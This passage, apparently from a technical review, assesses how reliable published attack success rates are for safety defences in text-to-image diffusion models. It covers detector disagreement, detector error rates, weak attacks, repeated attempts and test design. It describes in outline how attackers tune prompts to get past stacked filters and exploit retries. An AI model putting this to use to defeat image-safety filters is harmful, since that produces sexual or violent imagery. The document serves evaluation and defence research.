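DTVI's two stages together did as well on I2P as they would if their errors were unrelated, and better than that on the two adversarial sets. However, the text stage can weaken a concept without removing it, which leaves less for the attention stage to remove, so the two stages may succeed together where each fails alone. A prompt filter and an output classifier can't combine partial corrections in this way, because each only passes or blocks.

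Kil and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they combined SAFREE with either Safe Denoiser or SGF, two methods that also steer the denoising away from unsafe content. Across the four nudity sets, the share of pictures with full nudity rose in four of the eight comparisons and fell in the other four. On P4D, it rose from 21.2% with SAFREE alone to 24.5% with one addition and 25.8% with the other. A second layer that caught half of SAFREE's misses would have reduced it to about 11%. The comparison doesn't include either addition by itself, so the additions may be weak, or they may miss the same pictures as SAFREE.

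Layers are less likely to fail independently when an attacker tunes the prompts. An attacker who sees only the service's final output tests each prompt against all the layers at once and keeps those that get past every layer. Extra layers can still make the search harder, as the combined attack on DSS's gate and correction suggests (Section 4).

An output classifier is probably the most useful addition to attention steering, because it doesn't rely on the prompt or the attention layers. In the strongest test on sexual content, 25.5% of images got past DSS. Stable Diffusion's safety checker missed about 11% of sexual images from ordinary prompts, so adding it would cut the rate to about 3% if its misses were unrelated to those of DSS. If it missed every image that got past DSS, the rate would stay at 25.5%. This checker would probably make no difference for weapons.

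## How far can the reported success rates be trusted?

An attack success rate depends on the detector and the attack as well as on the defence. The detector made a large difference for introspective attention modulation, the method from Section 5 that rewrites FLUX's attention maps. Azam and colleagues report that at the strongest setting, the defence failed on 39.6% of the I2P images when NudeNet was the detector, but on 1.7% when the vision-language model Qwen-VL was used instead.

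### Same defence, two detectors

NudeNet gives each exposed body part a confidence score, and Azam and colleagues counted genitalia, breasts and buttocks that scored above 0.6. A half-hidden breast that scored 0.55 would count at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6. The reported rate also depends on which body parts are counted. Tae and colleagues found a rate of 19.65% for undefended FLUX when they counted only explicit nudity, and 51.58% when they also counted parts such as armpits and feet.

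Qwen-VL is a general model that answers questions about pictures. The researchers asked it whether each image was unsafe without giving it any labelled examples, so the result depends on how they worded the question. The two detectors' results were much closer on the SneakyPrompt prompts, at 70.5% and 48.0%. I2P prompts are often only suggestive and probably produce more borderline pictures, where the choice of standard matters most.

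The choice of detector can even change whether a defence appears to help. MCE, an erasure method in the same comparison, lowered the NudeNet rate on I2P from 56.3% to 47.2% but raised the Qwen-VL rate from 8.1% to 9.0%.

Qwen-VL's counts for individual body parts also vary oddly between methods. After erasure with ESD, it flagged 91 images for genitalia, 91 for breasts and 91 for buttocks. The counts after introspective attention modulation were 2, 16 and 1, so Qwen-VL did label the body parts separately, which makes the identical counts for ESD hard to explain.

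It is also unclear which images the rates cover. Azam and colleagues describe I2P as about 4,500 prompts and say they generated four images for each, or about 18,000 in total, but Qwen-VL's counts imply a total of only about 930 (Section 5). They may have used only the sexual prompts. If NudeNet and Qwen-VL judged different sets of images, the two rates aren't comparable.

If the two detectors judged the same 930 or so images, they disagreed on at least 350. People could estimate the true success rate by labelling a random 100 of those. If the labellers agreed with NudeNet on half of the 100, and the detectors were right wherever they agreed with each other, the true rate would be about 21%, give or take four percentage points.

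A measure's name can also be misleading. On MMA-Diffusion, the paper reports a "nudity removal rate" of 76.5% for the defence and 45.9% for the undefended model. An undefended model removes nothing, so the figure is probably the share of images without nudity. If so, the defence lowered the share of images with nudity from 54.1% to 23.5%.

### How often detectors are wrong

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, compared detectors with human labels on about 10,000 images, half of them AI-generated. They report F1 scores, which count both misses and false alarms and reach 1 for a perfect detector. These are the scores on the AI-generated half:

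| Detector | Sexual | Shocking | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.596 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Q16 | n/a | 0.836 | 0.612 | 0.336 |
| LLaVA | 0.866 | 0.826 | 0.632 | 0.169 |
| GPT-4V | 0.827 | 0.875 | 0.712 | 0.254 |

NudeNet scored 0.596, which means it made about 136 mistakes for every 100 unsafe images it flagged correctly. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, scored 0.866 and made about 31. To score that high, it must have caught at least 76% of the unsafe images.

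If NudeNet's 39.6% were correct, Qwen-VL would have missed about 96% of the nude images, far more than LLaVA or GPT-4V missed. This is weak evidence that NudeNet's figure is too high, because Qu and colleagues didn't test Qwen-VL, and changes in wording alone moved GPT-4V's overall score between 0.61 and 0.71. Azam and colleagues also describe the undefended model's sample pictures as highly explicit, which is hard to reconcile with a Qwen-VL rate of only 8.1%. Without human labels, I2P's true nudity rate remains uncertain.

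Detector errors can also make a defence that damages pictures look more effective than it is. Chen and colleagues found that NudeNet missed between 4.4% and 14.4% of nude images, and that poor image quality made misses more likely. NudeNet and Q16 also generally recognised fewer unsafe photographs as unsafe when Qu and colleagues made them look more and more like oil paintings. A steering method that turns a photograph into a painting could therefore lower the measured rate of nudity without removing any.

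Gong and colleagues used Q16 to measure sexual content in their tests of DSS, although Qu and colleagues place sexual content outside Q16's scope. Q16 does respond to such images, since it flagged 93.5% to 96.0% of those that the tuned prompts of Gong and colleagues produced without DSS. But it may miss milder nudity, which would make the reported 25.5% too low, or flag clothed figures in disturbing scenes, which would make it too high.

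With known error rates, a measured rate can be corrected. If p is the true share of unsafe images, m the share of unsafe images that the detector misses and f the share of safe images that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

and therefore

p = (r − f)/(1 − m − f)

For hateful images, Qu and colleagues found that Q16 had m = 30.6% and f = 16.6%. In Section 3, CASteer lowered the share of images that Q16 flagged for hate by about a third, from 44.2% to 29.0%. The formula corrects these shares to 52% and 23%, a cut of more than half, so CASteer may work better on hate than its published figures suggest. The correction is only rough, because the error rates come from a mixture of real and generated images, and Q16 did worse on the generated ones. But with f = 16.6%, Q16 would still flag 16.6% of images even if a defence removed every hateful one.

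According to *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked unsafe for any reason. Other image classifiers in the same study caught 99.5% of the sexual images but 58.8% of the violent ones.

Human labels aren't perfect either. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images and agreed with a kappa of 0.786, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The safety checker matched their final labels 59.0% of the time, and Moderation API, the best of the three detectors, matched them 89.2% of the time. The annotators for UnsafeBench reached a kappa of only 0.47, but their task was harder because they covered eleven kinds of harm and could also mark an image as impossible to judge. A human check needs a written definition of the blocked concept and at least two people who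 label the images independently.

### A low rate may mean a weak attack

Even with a perfect detector, researchers can't tell whether a defence stopped an attack or the attack would have failed anyway. Tae and colleagues found that several existing attacks, some of them ported from one model to another, produced an erased concept less often than plain prompts did. An attack built for Stable Diffusion may fail on FLUX simply because FLUX also uses a different text encoder.

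The same problem arose earlier in research on image classifiers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. An attack's success rate is therefore only a minimum for how often a defence can fail, because a failed attempt may only mean that the search stopped too early or pursued the wrong goal.

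The attack success rate against DSS for sexual content rose from 2.5% on fixed Ring-A-Bell prompts to 25.5% under the strongest attack designed for it (Section 4). Azam and colleagues don't report a rate for introspective attention modulation under an attack designed for that method.

Researchers can check for a weak attack by running the same prompts without the defence, as Gong and colleagues did, to see whether they produce the concept at all. They can also give the search more time. If the success rate keeps rising, the published figure reflects the search budget as much as the defence. An attack is also suspect if it uses more knowledge of the defence than another attack but does worse, as happened with DSS (Section 4).

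A test labelled "adversarial" may not use adversarial prompts. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a stress test with MMA-Diffusion, but the data it lists are that attack's "target prompts". These appear to be the plain requests the attack starts from, not the reworded versions.

### Forty tries at 2.5%

Most papers report a rate per image, but a user whose first attempt fails can try again. If every attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

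1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At DSS's 2.5%, forty attempts give 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%.

| Rate per image | 10 attempts | 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 22% | 64% |
| 25.5% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Repeated attempts also magnify the uncertainty. If the 2.5% was five images out of 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%. The chance of success in forty attempts could then be from about 28% to 90%.

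Attempts with the same prompt aren't independent, though, because some prompts work much better than others. In the extreme case, 2.5% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 2.5% per image, but trying a randomly chosen prompt forty times also has only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once. For real prompts, that chance falls between 2.5% and the 64% expected if attempts were independent.

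Xue and colleagues' results allow a direct check. Their defence, SafeDIG, steers a diffusion transformer's activations with the help of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of features. They made ten images for each prompt and counted an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. These are the results for I2P's sexual prompts on FLUX.1-dev, next to what independence would predict:

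| | Unsafe images | Prompts with at least one, if independent | Prompts with at least one, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.49% | 83.5% | 44.56% |
| SafeDIG | 7.98% | 56.5% | 30.29% |

The failures cluster on certain prompts. SafeDIG's two measured rates are consistent with about a third of the prompts each failing a quarter of the time and the rest never failing. Other patterns would also fit, but not one in which failures are independent of the prompt.

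How effective a defence looks also depends on which rate is reported. SafeDIG halved the share of unsafe images but reduced the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image by only a third. Across all seven I2P categories, SAeUron, which Xue and colleagues tested on the same model, lowered the share of unsafe images from 24.74% to 21.02% but raised the share of prompts that produced at least one from 53.97% to 57.31%.

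Clustering protects a service only from people who keep repeating one prompt. Someone who draws a new prompt at random from the test set each time gets independent attempts, so the 64% applies. That person can also reuse any prompt that works, since it is more likely than average to work again.

### What would a convincing test include?

A convincing test would start by stating the attacker's access, using something like the four levels in Section 1. A rate for typed prompts tells an operator nothing about users who can load a LoRA. The attacks then need to target the particular defence, including its gate and its correction. The two most relevant sets of tests compare as follows:

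| | Gong and colleagues | Azam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Prompts or text vectors, with knowledge of DSS | Fixed prompts on a model with an unsafe adapter |
| Attacks built for the defence | Yes | No |
| Unsafe adapters | None | One in the main tests |
| Success counted per | Image | Image |
| Harmless prompts | Ordinary captions | Ordinary captions |

Neither paper tests an adapter together with an attack built for the defence. An operator who accepts user adapters needs results from such a test, preferably with several adapters trained in different ways, including some trained with the steering switched on.

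Each prompt also needs several random seeds, because the starting noise can determine whether the concept appears. The results should include both the success rate per image and the share of attackers who succeed at least once within a fixed number of attempts. For example, testing 100 separate goals with forty images each would produce 4,000 images but only 100 results per attacker, so the margin of error for that share could be as large as ten percentage points. Treating the images as 4,000 independent trials would make the share look far more precise than it is.

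Harmless prompts need to go through the same test with the same settings, since a model that returns a grey square for every request has an attack success rate of zero. Ordinary captions will reveal that kind of failure but can miss damage to related concepts (Section 6). Tests should therefore include requests for beachwear when steering targets nudity, and for kitchen knives when it targets weapons. People should also check a sample of the resulting pictures, because a detector that wrongly flags a swimsuit would count a correct picture as a failed defence.
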